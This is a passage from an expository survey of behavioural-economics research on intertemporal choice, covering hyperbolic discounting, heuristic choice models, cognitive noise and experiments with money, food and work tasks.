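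The third rule, however, can produce circular preferences. For example, someone who follows it may find $100 today as good as $160 in six months. She prefers that $160 to $240 in a year, because she would need $256 to wait the extra six months. But she also prefers the $240 to $100 today, because she needs only $220 to wait the whole year. No set of values for the three payments is consistent with all of these preferences.

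### Larger sums, losses and wording

People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, which researchers call the magnitude effect. Frederick and colleagues report that Thaler's respondents found $15 now as good as $60 in a year, $250 now as good as $350, and $3,000 now as good as $4,000, which imply yearly discount rates of 139%, 34% and 29%. Curved utility would again produce the opposite pattern, since it should make the extra $1,000 on top of $3,000 less tempting relative to its size.

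People also discount gains more steeply than losses. In a study by Loewenstein that Frederick and colleagues describe, participants considered receiving $10 now as good as receiving $21 in a year, but losing $10 now only as bad as losing $15 in a year. These answers imply yearly discount rates of 74% for gains and 41% for losses. One proposed reason, which Cohen and colleagues mention, is that waiting for a loss is itself unpleasant, so people gain little by putting it off.

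People can also answer the same choice differently depending on which option the researcher presents as the starting point. Frederick and colleagues give another example from Loewenstein, about a video recorder. People who expected to receive it in a year would pay an average of $54 to have it at once, while those who expected it at once wanted an average of $126 to wait a year. Both groups were valuing the same one-year difference, but the first saw it as a speed-up and the second as a delay.

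Smaller changes in wording also affect people's choices. Cohen and colleagues note that people choose more patiently when they read a calendar date for each payment instead of a number of days to wait. Magen, Dweck and Gross spelled out the $0 payment implied by each option. An offer of $5 today or $6.20 in 26 days became "$5 today and $0 in 26 days" or "$0 today and $6.20 in 26 days." People then took the $5 less often, although the amounts and dates were the same.

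One interpretation is that the added zero draws attention to the opportunity cost, the value of what a person gives up by choosing an option. If so, spelling out the opportunity cost should not always make people more patient, because the later option sometimes has the larger one. In *The hidden opportunity cost of time effect on intertemporal choice*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2015) offered students one day of extracurricular activity tomorrow or two days of it in a week. When the offer didn't mention studying, 4 of 56 students chose the single day. When it mentioned that each day of activity meant losing a day of studying, 28 of 50 chose it.

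### A true hyperbolic preference

The most familiar explanation for the falling rate is that people really care more about a given delay when it is close. If so, their preferences should reverse in favour of the earlier reward as it approaches. Most researchers have looked for this reversal by asking about near and distant pairs in one sitting, but Read and colleagues argue that only a study that follows the same people over time can test for it.

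They ran two such studies. In the first, 128 people made choices on four consecutive Tuesdays. Someone might choose between £21 in one week and £22 in two weeks, then choose again a week later, when the £21 was due within a day. People changed their minds 86 times between the most distant and the immediate versions of a choice, switching to the earlier payment 44 times and to the later one 42 times.

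Read and colleagues made the early reward more immediate in their second study. They offered 201 Americans a choice between a $20 Amazon gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five. Three weeks later, participants had an unexpected chance to choose again, this time between $20 within the hour and $21 in two weeks. Nineteen people switched to the earlier certificate and 20 to the later one.

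Hyperbolic discounting predicts that a clear majority of switches will be toward the earlier reward, but Read and colleagues estimated the true proportion at between 43% and 58%. On the first Tuesday of the first study, 47% of participants took the earlier payment when it was immediate, compared with 38% or 39% when it was further off. This is the usual difference between near and distant pairs, but it didn't predict what people did as time passed.

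Other studies that followed people over time found conflicting results. Ainslie and Haendel recorded 26 switches to the earlier payment and 4 to the later one among patients in a substance-abuse programme. Sayman and Öncüler recorded 29 switches to the earlier payment and 66 to the later one among business students. Read and colleagues suspect that participants in both studies discussed their choices, which would have pushed the patients toward having money for the weekend and the students toward the better return. The patients may also have realised that their first choice wasn't binding.

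The two newer studies avoided these problems, but they involved only an extra £1 or $1 and cannot rule out that bigger sums or a snack within reach would tempt people more. They also show that people change their minds for ordinary reasons. One woman had been happy to wait for the larger certificate, then remembered that her husband's birthday was coming up and took the immediate $20 instead.

### The risk that the reward never arrives

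A person might also discount a later payment because she doubts she will get it. If the chance of the payment falling through, known as the hazard, is the same every month, she will discount exponentially. With a 5% monthly hazard, the chance that the payment is still coming is 95% after one month and 0.95², or about 90%, after two.

The result changes if she doesn't know the hazard. Suppose she thinks the experimenter is equally likely to be reliable, with a 1% monthly hazard, or unreliable, with a 30% monthly hazard. The promise then has a 15.5% chance of failing in the first month. If it is still good after a year, the experimenter is almost certainly reliable, so it has only about a 1.4% chance of failing in the thirteenth month. Looking ahead from today, she should therefore discount steeply for the first month of delay and hardly at all for the thirteenth.

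Sozou and Azfar showed that uncertainty of this kind can produce a falling discount rate in someone who has no special preference for the present. One version gives exactly the hyperbolic formula. Let λ be the hazard, so that a promise survives a delay D with probability e^(−λD), and let her beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging over those beliefs gives

∫₀^∞ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λD) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + D) = 1/(1 + kD).

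Read and colleagues use post-dated cheques to show how choices based on doubts about payment differ from those of a true hyperbolic discounter. Offered $100 in cash today or a cheque for $110 in four weeks, a person should take the cash if she thinks the cheque is less than about 90% likely to clear. If she is instead choosing between cheques dated 26 and 30 weeks from now, both are risky, so she may as well take the larger. She has no reason to change her mind after 26 weeks, because if the first cheque is still good by then, the second probably is too. This would account for Read and colleagues' Tuesday results, in which people were less patient about near pairs but did not become less patient over time.

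Risk can't explain subadditivity, though. The chance that a promise survives a year equals the chance that it survives six months multiplied by the chance that it then survives another six, so dividing the year should make no difference to the total discount. Impatience also still falls as delays lengthen when researchers try to remove risk, either by telling participants to assume payment is certain or by putting vouchers with different start dates into their accounts on the same day.

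### Comparing amounts and dates by simple rules

All the explanations so far assume that a participant works out what each payment is worth to her and picks the better one. She could instead compare the two amounts and the two dates, and decide which difference matters more. In *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, Scholten and Read argue that subadditivity and its opposite show that people compare options this way. If the value of a payment depends on the alternative, the discounting over the parts of a year need not add up to the discounting over the whole year.

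Ericson, White and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, turned this idea into the intertemporal choice heuristic, or ITCH, model. A person choosing between x₁ dollars at time t₁ and x₂ dollars at a later time t₂ makes four comparisons: how many more dollars, how much more in proportion, how much longer, and how much longer in proportion. The probability that she chooses the later payment is

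P = L[b₀ + b₁(x₂ − x₁) + b₂(x₂ − x₁)/x* + b₃(t₂ − t₁) + b₄(t₂ − t₁)/t*].

Here x* is the average of the two amounts and t* is the average of the two delays. b₀ is a general leaning toward one option, and the other b's are the weights she gives to the comparisons. The logistic function, L(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the sum into a probability.

Ericson and colleagues give an example with b₀ at zero, both money weights at 0.1 and both time weights at −0.1. For $10 today or $20 tomorrow, the sum is 1 + 0.07 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.77, and the probability of waiting is 68%. A front-end delay of ten days makes the extra day a much smaller proportion of the average delay, so the last term shrinks from −0.2 to about −0.01 and the probability rises to 72%. If the amounts are instead $100 today and $200 tomorrow, only the difference in dollars changes, from 10 to 100, and the probability rises above 99%. The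 model produces a small front-end delay effect and a large magnitude effect without a discount function.

The model can also produce subadditivity. The proportional difference in time is 12/6, or 2, between today and a year from now. It is also 2 between today and six months from now, and 6/9, or 0.67, between six months and a year from now. The two halves together therefore count for 2.67, more than the undivided year. The effects of wording are harder for the model to account for. It accommodates them by letting b₀ differ between versions of a question, but this does not explain why the wording mattered.

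DRIFT, a related model from Read, Frederick and Scholten, also uses the absolute and proportional differences in money. It adds the interest rate that the later payment offers and a term for whether the question sounds like an investment, but it uses only the absolute difference in time.

Ericson and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 people recruited online, who each made 25 hypothetical choices presented in one of five wordings. They fitted each model to three quarters of the data and used it to predict the remaining quarter, repeating this for 100 random splits of the data. ITCH, DRIFT and Scholten and Read's tradeoff model predicted choices better than exponential, hyperbolic and beta-delta discounting with every wording.

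In *Modeling choices in delay discounting*, Wulff and van den Bos (2018) reanalysed the data and objected that Ericson and colleagues had compared the models by fitting one set of weights or one discount rate to everybody. Fitted that way, the discounting models predicted little better than chance, perhaps because patient and impatient people had to share a single rate. When Wulff and van den Bos fitted the models to each person separately, both kinds improved greatly.

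They also objected to the measure of error, which was the average absolute gap between the predicted probability and the choice, scored as 0 or 1. Suppose someone chooses the later payment 70% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 70% has an average error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a model that wrongly predicts she will always wait has an error of only 0.30. Wulff and van den Bos preferred log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and gives the correct 70% prediction the best score. With that measure and a different rule for turning values into choices, the discounting models outperformed the heuristic ones.

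The reanalysis removes the evidence that simple rules predict better, but it doesn't establish that discounting models do. Wulff and van den Bos point out that 25 choices are few for fitting a model to one person. The offers also included amounts as high as $101,000 but no wait longer than six weeks, so the data may not distinguish the models well. Even if a model predicted choices well, that would not show how people made them. Amasino, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) addressed that question in *Amount and time exert independent influences on intertemporal choice*, using a model in which evidence for each option builds up until the person decides. They concluded that people compare amounts and times separately.

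### The difficulty of the question

Perhaps people find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth to them. Someone unsure how much a delay should matter might give a middling answer whether the delay is a month or seven years. Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, describe the average answer as a mixture of the answer a person would give if she could calculate perfectly and a default she would give without thinking.

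Suppose the payment loses 4% of its value to her each month, which compounds to 39% a year. She gives the correct value a weight of 60% and a default of half the payment a weight of 40%. These weights are invented for illustration.

| Delay | Correct value, as a share of the payment | Her answer | Yearly loss of value implied by her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| 12 months | 61% | 57% | 43% |
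| 84 months | 3% | 22% | 19% |

She seems extremely impatient over a month and quite patient over seven years, although her underlying discount rate never changes. Her discounting is also subadditive. Her answer for a six-month wait is 67%, so two such waits multiply to 45%, but her answer for the whole year is 57%. A front-end delay makes no difference, because it doesn't change the length of the wait. This kind of mistake would produce all three of the findings about time that no discount function could reconcile.

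In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested the idea with a task that has the arithmetic of discounting but no delay. In the ordinary version, participants valued a payment such as $42 in 12 months. In the other version, called an atemporal mirror, they valued "$42 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removed 4%. The researchers repeatedly told participants that this money would be paid immediately, and it was, so neither impatience nor doubt about future payment can affect the answer. The correct value is 42 × 0.96¹², or $25.73, and any other answer is a mistake that could cost the participant money.

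Five hundred people did both versions in random order, with 18 matching price lists in each. The longest delay was seven years, which corresponded to 84 rounds of shrinking in the mirror. The delayed payments were hypothetical, but each participant had a one-in-five chance of a bonus based on either the mirror or a separate task about risk. For the main comparison, Enke and colleagues used only the version each person saw first, so that experience with one version could not influence answers in the other.

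The two sets of answers had nearly the same shape. People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. In the delayed task, the yearly loss of value their answers implied fell by 5.6 percentage points with each additional year. In the mirror, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 additional shrinkings, 86% as much. Subadditivity was at least as strong in the mirror as in the delayed task.

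The same people also tended to give low values in both. For matching questions, the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.34 after Enke and colleagues removed the differences between questions that would affect everyone. Other researchers have found a roughly equal correlation when people repeat the same delayed task months later. A correlation of 0.34 still leaves about 88% of the variation in the delayed answers unexplained, so patience or other differences between people could also matter a good deal.

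A similar shape doesn't prove that the cause is the same, so the other evidence in the paper matters. In the mirror version, people are told to apply a percentage repeatedly, and few people may think about "$42 in 12 months" that way. Both versions also used the same price lists, so a participant who tended to switch near the middle of any list would look hyperbolic in both. That habit would be a mistake rather than a time preference, but it would have little to do with the difficulty of discounting.

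### Uncertain and inconsistent answers

If mistakes cause the pattern, it should be strongest in people who doubt their own answers. Enke and Graeber measured this doubt as cognitive uncertainty, a person's uncertainty about which decision is best given their own preferences. After each price list, participants saw the range in which they had switched and stated how certain they were that their true value lay within it. A participant who was 80% certain had a cognitive uncertainty of 20%. The researchers checked that participants understood the question was about their own valuation, not about whether the money would arrive.

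In a study by Enke and colleagues, 645 people made hypothetical choices about money and expressed some uncertainty in 75% of their decisions. They also saw two of the lists of choices again without warning, and gave a different answer the second time in 60% of cases. As the delay rose from one month to seven years, the implied yearly loss of value fell by a factor of 4.5 for uncertain decisions and by a factor of 2 for certain ones. When people were both certain and consistent, the decline was a tenth as strong as in the remaining decisions. Enke and colleagues conclude that mistakes cause at least 90% of the decline.

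That figure is probably too precise. Confident, consistent people may differ from others in ways unrelated to mistakes, such as how patient they are. Enke and colleagues acknowledge that someone who always picks the end of a list will also look perfectly consistent. The link with uncertainty also appears when they compare each person's more uncertain decisions with her less uncertain ones, which answers part of this objection. In a separate test, Enke and Graeber let participants change their decision and follow the advice of professional economists. Uncertain participants were twice as likely to do so, which suggests that they had not simply been expressing a firm preference for earlier money.

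The researchers also made the same choices harder for 302 people by writing either the amounts or the delays as arithmetic expressions and setting a 25-second time limit. A payment of $40 became "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12". Average uncertainty rose from 21.7% to 35.2%, and the share of inconsistent answers rose from 60.4% to 67.2%. Impatience also fell more steeply with the length of the delay, by 8.8 percentage points a year instead of 6.9. Because the arithmetic and the time limit were introduced together, it is unclear how much each contributed, but neither should have changed how much people cared about the future.

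Difficulty is therefore the best-supported explanation for falling impatience and subadditivity in choices about money. It explains less about the other patterns. Enke and colleagues did not study the magnitude effect or the difference between gains and losses, though they expect similar mistakes to affect both. A pull toward the middle also does not explain why adding "and $0" makes people more patient, or why they want more money to give up a video recorder for a year than they would pay to get it a year early.

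### What remains of present bias

The mirror also shows that a researcher can easily find present bias that isn't there. Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta formula to the mirror answers, for which the correct β is 1 because nothing is delayed. They recovered the monthly δ of 0.96 built into the task, but estimated β at 0.85. In a delayed task, a researcher would read that as strong present bias. The same fit to the delayed answers gave a β of 0.77. In the larger group of 645 people, those who were more uncertain and inconsistent had a lower β.

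In the delayed task, adding a front-end delay, which moves both payments four or six months into the future, reduced the implied yearly loss of value by about 4 percentage points, a small sign of present bias. In the mirror, the equivalent change increased it by about 4 points, so mistakes don't seem to create the effect and may even hide some of it. Cognitive uncertainty was unrelated to the effect, as Enke and Graeber had predicted before collecting their data, and writing the amounts and delays as sums did not strengthen it. Comparing pairs with and without a front-end delay is therefore a better way to measure present bias than inferring it from the curve.

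These results don't settle whether people would discount exponentially if they made no mistakes. They show that an exponential discounter who found the question difficult would give hyperbolic answers, but a person with a hyperbolic preference could find it difficult too.

They also reveal little about present bias in consumption, since most of the choices concerned money, which people need not spend on the day it arrives. Enke and colleagues came closest to studying consumption in an experiment where 500 people chose between restaurant delivery vouchers, each valid for seven days from its start date, with a one-in-four chance of receiving what they chose. The front-end delay effect was again about 4 percentage points. But a voucher that can be used at any time this week is different from an immediate meal, so the small effect does not contradict the stronger present bias that other researchers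 find for food and effort. Enke and colleagues suggest that difficulty may also distort choices about consumption, since a person must still weigh what she gets against how long she waits, but they had no mirror task for meals.

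## Does a choice between dated payments measure impatience?

A person who takes $20 today instead of $30 in a week has chosen when to receive money, but not necessarily when to consume anything. She could keep the $20 for a month, or wait for the $30 and buy lunch today with money she already has. In the discounted utility model, impatience concerns the timing of satisfaction, which comes from consumption. A money choice therefore measures impatience only if people's consumption follows the dates of the payments.

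Ericson and Laibson trace this objection to the British philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1928, nine years before Samuelson published his model. He pointed out that anyone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate r should find £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year equally good, because she can exchange one for the other. Her discount rate for money is then r, whatever her discount rate for satisfaction. Economists call money fungible, meaning that any dollar can replace any other, including one that arrives on a different date if the person can borrow or save.

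### If people spread their spending over time

In the standard lifecycle model, people save and borrow to keep their consumption fairly even as their income rises and falls. Cohen and colleagues calculate that in this model, a 20-year-old who unexpectedly receives $100 should raise her consumption by about $5 a year, or roughly a cent a day. If the $100 came a week later, her consumption during that week would hardly change, so her choice of date is almost no evidence of how she feels about waiting for consumption.

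Being unable to borrow makes less difference than one might expect. Cohen and colleagues imagine a student with two years of college left who can't borrow against her future salary. She should spread the $100 over those two years, which adds about 15 cents to her daily spending.

A person who can borrow and save at market interest rates should choose whichever payment is worth more at those rates. Suppose the rate is 5% a year, and a researcher offers her $100 today or $120 in a year. If she chooses the $120, she can borrow about $114 today and repay the loan when the payment arrives. She should therefore choose the later payment even if she cares only about how much she can spend today. If the later payment is only $103, she should take the $100 and save it, because she will then have $105 in a year. At this interest rate, patient and impatient people should all switch to the later payment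 when it rises above $105.

Most people pay more to borrow than they earn on savings. If a person can save at 2% a year and borrow at 20%, and is offered $100 now or a larger payment in a year, she should reject any later payment below $102 and accept any above $120. According to Cohen and colleagues, Coller and Williams inferred a person's discount rate from answers between these limits and took answers outside them to reflect only the market rates available to her.

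Cubitt and Read (2005), in *Can intertemporal choice experiments elicit time preferences for consumption?*, call this the censored data view and object that even an answer between the two market rates doesn't reveal the discount rate. Someone might enjoy consuming an extra $20 next month more than an extra $15 this month, and still choose to receive $15 this month because she can spend part of it now and keep the rest.

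An invented example shows how misleading her answer could be. Suppose she has no other money, can save at no interest but can't borrow, and gives both months the same weight. Her satisfaction each month equals the square root of what she spends. If she waits for the $20, she can spend it only next month, which brings √20, or 4.5 units of satisfaction. If she receives the $15 now, she can spend $7.50 in each month, which brings 2 × √7.5, or 5.5 units, so she takes the $15. A researcher who assumed that she would spend the $15 all at once, for √15, or 3.9 units, would conclude that she gives next month less than 87% of the weight of this one, although she doesn't discount at all. If she had plenty of other money to spend, she would gain less by dividing the $15 and might wait for the $20, so her answer also depends on her other resources.

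People don't seem to answer as full smoothers would, however. Ericson and Laibson report that representative samples in Denmark and Germany required returns of about 28% and 30% a year, more than almost any credit card charges. A smoother with a credit card would accept the later payment for a much lower return. Coller and Williams explained to some participants how to compare the offers with market rates, but Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) note in *Working Over Time* that this had only a small effect. Most participants apparently don't compare the offers with the rates at which they could borrow or invest elsewhere, but they don't necessarily spend each payment on the day they get it.

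### If people spend each payment when it arrives

Nearly 90% of the 222 publications that Cohen and colleagues surveyed assumed, explicitly or implicitly, that people consume each payment when they receive it. Under this assumption, a researcher can turn the required rate of return into a discount rate.

Suppose a person is indifferent between x₁ dollars at time t₁ and x₂ dollars at a later time t₂, both in years. Let her utility from spending x dollars be x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but not including 1, measures how quickly she loses interest in extra money. When γ is 0, her utility rises in proportion to the amount, and when γ is ½, it rises with the square root. If she discounts exponentially at a yearly rate ρ, her indifference means that

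e^(−ρt₁) · x₁^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) = e^(−ρt₂) · x₂^(1−γ)/(1 − γ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ρ = (1 − γ) · ln(x₂/x₁)/(t₂ − t₁).

The term ln(x₂/x₁) is the required rate of return. For someone indifferent between $100 now and $130 in a year, it is 26.2%, so ρ is 26.2% if γ is 0 and 13.1% if γ is ½.

To use the formula, a researcher must assume that the person spends the whole payment on the day it arrives and doesn't cut back on anything else. The formula also leaves out everything else the person consumes that day and sets the utility of consuming nothing at zero. The researcher must also assume that the person's utility function has the same shape on both dates, that the person's discount rate is constant, and that the person is certain of receiving either payment.

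Of course, people do consume other things. Some researchers therefore add a fixed amount of background consumption, b, to each date. They compare the satisfaction a payment adds on top of b, so that indifference means

D(t₁) · [u(b + x₁) − u(b)] = D(t₂) · [u(b + x₂) − u(b)],

where D is the weight of each date and u is utility. The table applies this to the same answer, $100 now or $130 in a year, with γ at ½.

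| Other consumption on each date | Implied discount rate per year |
|---|---|
| None | 13.1% |
| $100 | 22.1% |
| $1,000 | 25.5% |

As the assumed value of b, the participant's other spending, grows, the payment becomes small relative to the total and the curvature of utility matters less. The estimated discount rate then approaches the full 26.2%. Researchers seldom observe this spending, and their assumption about it can almost double the estimate.

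Background consumption, meaning what a person would spend anyway, can also differ between the two dates. Suppose a woman spends $20 a day just before payday and $80 a day just after it, gets satisfaction equal to the square root of her daily spending, and doesn't discount at all. An extra $10 before payday adds √30 − √20, or about 1.0 units of satisfaction. An extra $15 after payday adds √95 − √80, or about 0.8, so she takes the earlier $10. If the researcher postpones both payments until after payday, she takes the $15. Her answers look like present bias, but she switches because extra money is more useful to her when she has less of it. Cohen and colleagues credit the economist Noor with showing that changes in background consumption can make an exponential discounter appear to reverse her preferences.

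### What people do with their payments

In studies of tax rebates, households spent the money faster than the lifecycle model predicts, but not all on receipt. Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate by Broda and Parker that American households spent 65% of their 2008 rebates, which averaged about $1,000, within three months, compared with 5% a year in the lifecycle example. For earlier rebates of $300 to $600, Ericson and Laibson report that households spent 20% to 40% on non-durable goods over three months.

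Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales looked for similar evidence among participants in a money choice experiment. Some had chosen an immediate cheque over a larger one two weeks later. According to Cohen and colleagues, more than half of these people then took over two weeks to cash it, by which time they could have had the larger cheque. Ericson and Laibson caution that people can spend against a cheque before cashing it, by drawing on money already in their accounts. Still, these participants can't have urgently needed cash.

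If people's answers depend on what they can borrow and save, the answers should change when their household's finances do. Krupka and Stephens (2013), in *The stability of measured time preferences*, tested this with interviews from 1972 to 1974. According to Cohen and colleagues, the 1,194 participants required lower returns after their finances improved. Over the whole period, the required return rose by 35 percentage points. Krupka and Stephens connect their results to inflation as well as household income. When prices rise faster, lenders charge more and a later dollar buys less, so a person needs more dollars to wait even if her patience hasn't changed. They concluded that the answers reflect the interest rate a household faces, not its time preference.

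Meier and Sprenger's *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* found less support for this interpretation. Over two years, they gave about 1,400 people choices with real payments and compared the answers with tax records. The average answers didn't change. Some people gave different answers the second time, but the differences were unrelated to their income or to changes in it.

Both studies relied on income changes that the researchers did not control. Whatever changed a family's income could also have changed its outlook on the future. Haushofer and Fehr note in *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* that finding out whether poverty itself affects discounting requires income changes that come from outside the household.

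### Choices before and after payday

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing when to survey people. Among Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less, one group could start an online survey a week before payday and the other the day after. The groups were alike on average, except that the before-payday group was closer to running out of money. In the first of two studies, the typical person in that group had 22% less cash and 31% less in the bank.

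In Carvalho and colleagues' study, 1,060 people made 12 decisions about how to divide $500 between two cheques. The first cheque would go out either the same day or in four weeks, and the second would follow four or eight weeks later with interest. Making the first cheque immediate raised the amount people put into it by $10.60 more in the before-payday group than in the after-payday group. The groups responded similarly to the interest rate and to the length of the wait between cheques.

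The before-payday group therefore looked more present-biased. If being short of money had weakened people's self-control, the same difference should have appeared in choices that didn't involve money. Carvalho and colleagues tested this by asking participants to choose between a shorter survey (15 to 27 minutes) due within 5 days and a 30-minute survey due within 35 days. Participants would receive the same pay on the same dates whichever they chose. They then made the same choices with deadlines of 90 and 120 days.

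Both groups were more inclined to put off the work when the first deadline was near. Their implied monthly discount rate was about 9 percentage points higher with the 5-day deadline than with the 90-day one. But the before-payday group showed no more of this present bias than the other group, so a temporary shortage of cash explains its money choices better than a change in patience does. The before-payday effect on money choices was clear among people without a credit card, but half as large and not statistically significant among cardholders. This is weaker evidence for the cash explanation, because the difference between cardholders and others was itself not significant.

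An effect of $10.60 is small relative to a budget of $500. The true effect of being short of money is probably somewhat larger, because about 30% of the before-payday group started the survey on or after payday. Even so, most of what determined people's answers did not change with payday.

The result complicates a recommendation by Wang and colleagues, who consider cash a suitable reward only where people have very little access to credit. Without credit, participants can't compare the researcher's offer with a bank's. But they also can't borrow to cover the days before payday, so their answers depend more on when they next get paid.

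### Considering the payment in isolation

Researchers who use money reply that a participant may think about the experimenter's offer separately from the rest of her finances, which economists call narrow bracketing. She may choose as if she were going to spend the $20 today, even if she later leaves it in her account. Her answer would then reveal her impatience even though she didn't spend the money when she received it.

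The main estimates supporting this reply come from Andersen and colleagues, who used the double price list of dated payments and gambles to correct for curved utility in a representative sample of Danes. They assumed a fixed level of background consumption. Ericson and Laibson report that the average discount rate was about 10% a year, well below the 28% return that an earlier Danish sample had required. Andersen and colleagues also tried different assumptions about how long people take to spend a payment. According to Cohen and colleagues, the model fitted the answers best under the assumption that people spent the money as soon as they received it.

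This is less decisive than it sounds, because Andersen and colleagues could estimate the curvature only by assuming that people would spend their gambling winnings at once. If people planned to spread out their winnings, the estimate would be wrong, and the conclusion about when they spend dated payments might be wrong too.

*Can Intertemporal Choice Experiments Elicit Time Preferences for Consumption? Yes*, a direct reply to Cubitt and Read, accepts that some combinations of preferences and procedures would make money choices misleading, but its empirical test found those combinations implausible.

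Narrow bracketing can't be the whole explanation, though. A participant who ignored the rest of her finances would give the same answers before and after payday. Ericson and Laibson cite Carvalho and colleagues' experiment and work by Dean and Sautmann as evidence that income shocks affect money choices. The payday effect is small, which suggests that people mostly consider the offer by itself but give some thought to whether they need the cash.

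Economists could also assume that people value receiving money for its own sake, not only for the consumption it allows. A choice between dated payments would then measure impatience for money directly. Cohen and colleagues call this position coherent but note that economists rarely adopt it, because most economic work on saving assumes that people care about what they consume.

### Choices about food and drink

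If the problem is that people can save or borrow money, researchers can instead offer something that people consume on the spot. Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack to eat a week later, from a selection that included fruit and chocolate bars. When the day came, they unexpectedly let participants choose again. Cohen and colleagues report that people chose an unhealthy snack 51% of the time when deciding a week ahead, and 83% when they were about to eat it.

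People also choose differently when they are hungry, so Read and van Leeuwen varied the time of day. Some participants made both choices just after lunch, and others made both in the late afternoon. The table gives the share of participants who chose an unhealthy snack, as Ericson and Laibson report it.

| When participants made both choices | A week ahead | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| After lunch | 26% | 70% |
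| Late afternoon | 78% | 92% |

Hunger itself had a large effect, but people also switched toward unhealthy snacks when they were equally hungry on both occasions. The increase was smaller in the late afternoon, partly because so many had already chosen an unhealthy snack.

The switch is the kind of preference reversal that present bias predicts, but it could have another cause. Resisting a chocolate bar may be unpleasant when it is within reach but not when it is a week away. Ericson and Laibson explain that a person could then have consistent preferences throughout. She would want fruit next week if she could rule out the chocolate in advance, but would prefer the chocolate if she knew she would have to sit in front of it and refuse. The snack experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't provide a discount rate, because nobody measured how much better an apple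 is for a person than a chocolate bar.

McClure and colleagues came closer to the usual money task by using squirts of juice. Participants had gone without fluids for three hours and then eaten salty snacks, so the juice was immediately valuable to them. They chose between an earlier squirt and a later one within a single session of about an hour. Cohen and colleagues report that roughly 40% chose the earlier squirt when the options were now or in 5 minutes, about 30% when they were in 10 or 15 minutes, and about 20% when they were in 20 or 25 minutes.

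McClure and colleagues estimated a β of 0.52 from these choices, assuming that a person's satisfaction was proportional to the amount of juice. This β means that juice lost nearly half its value by not being immediate. The beta-delta formula doesn't fit the choices perfectly. It predicts that patience changes when the earlier squirt stops being immediate but not when its delay grows from 10 to 20 minutes, yet people became more patient then too. A β estimated from thirst over a few minutes may also be a poor guide to patience over months.

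People generally discount food and drink more steeply than money. Cohen and colleagues cite studies that found this with candy, soda, beer and chocolate, and households in Ubfal's Ugandan study discounted sugar, beef and plantains more steeply than cash. In the chocolate study, people who were impatient for chocolate tended to be impatient for money too, but impatience for one explained only 12% of the variation in impatience for the other. Part of the gap in discount rates may come from curvature. A second portion of chocolate usually adds less pleasure than the first, but most of these studies assumed that it adds as much.

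### Choices about work

Augenblick and colleagues used work instead of food. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks of tedious tasks. In one job, participants copied rows of blurry Greek letters by clicking an on-screen keyboard. In the other, they completed rows in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute.

In week 1, participants decided how to divide each job between week 2 and week 3. In week 2, just before starting work, they made the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. They could do up to 50 tasks in week 2, and each task they put off added between half a task and one and a half tasks to week 3. A computer then picked one of their decisions at random, and they had to carry it out.

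Several design details kept other considerations out of the decision. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in week 7, so dividing the work differently didn't change the amount or date of the pay. Participants also had to log in and do at least ten tasks of each job every week, so they couldn't avoid the nuisance of taking part by moving all the work to one date. Doing these tasks before each decision also reminded them how dull the work was.

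To see how the design reveals β, consider someone who must divide 50 tasks equally well between two dates, with no extra tasks for putting work off. Suppose the unpleasantness of a day's work rises with the square of the number of tasks, and that she has a β of 0.89 and no other reason to discount. A week ahead, both dates lie in the future, so β cancels out and she plans 25 tasks for each. On the first workday, the later tasks count for only 89% as much. She now does e tasks today, where the unpleasantness of one more task is equal on the two dates:

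2e = 0.89 × 2(50 − e).

This gives an e of about 23.5, so she puts off one and a half tasks. Augenblick and colleagues did the reverse, estimating the curvature from how people responded to the different rates for putting work off, and β from how their decisions changed between week 1 and week 2.

Participants assigned about 9% more tasks to week 2 when they decided in advance than when the day arrived. Ericson and Laibson give the resulting estimate of β, which is 1 for someone with no present bias, as 0.89. Seventy-five of the participants also divided $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, with any immediate payment in cash. For money, β was 0.97. When Augenblick and colleagues used only the three-week delays, they estimated β at 0.99 and couldn't distinguish it from 1.

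The same people therefore showed clearly more present bias about work than about money. The fungibility objection predicts this difference, since participants could borrow or save money outside the experiment but couldn't do the same with the Greek-letter task. The comparison is imperfect because the work choices covered one week and the money choices at least three. The sample was also small, and people willing to wait seven weeks for $100 may be more patient than most.

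People can change their plans for reasons other than present bias, such as an exam they didn't know about the week before. Augenblick and colleagues checked for this by repeating the work choices and offering participants a way to commit to their earlier decisions. The computer normally had a 10% chance of picking an earlier decision and a 90% chance of picking one made on the day, but participants could reverse these odds. Someone who expected useful news during the week would want to stay flexible. When commitment was free, 59% chose it, and they tended to be the people who had shown present bias in the first round. Almost nobody would pay for it, however, so either they didn't expect the problem to do them much harm or they didn't feel strongly about it.

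Carvalho and colleagues' survey task, which had more than 1,000 low-income participants, supports the finding that people put off work when it is near. Cohen and colleagues also cite a procrastination experiment by Bisin and Hyndman that found present bias in work.

### What food and work tasks leave uncontrolled

Researchers can control what participants eat or do in the laboratory, but not afterwards. Cohen and colleagues give the example of someone who eats ice cream during an experiment and then skips her afternoon snack. If she fully makes up for the ice cream by the end of the day, the experiment has hardly changed what she consumed that day. Wang and colleagues add that people can store many goods, so even a snack may have no fixed date of consumption. They consider work harder to move to another time, because nobody can save up physical effort or willpower precisely. But a person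 who has worked hard in an experiment may still do less that evening.

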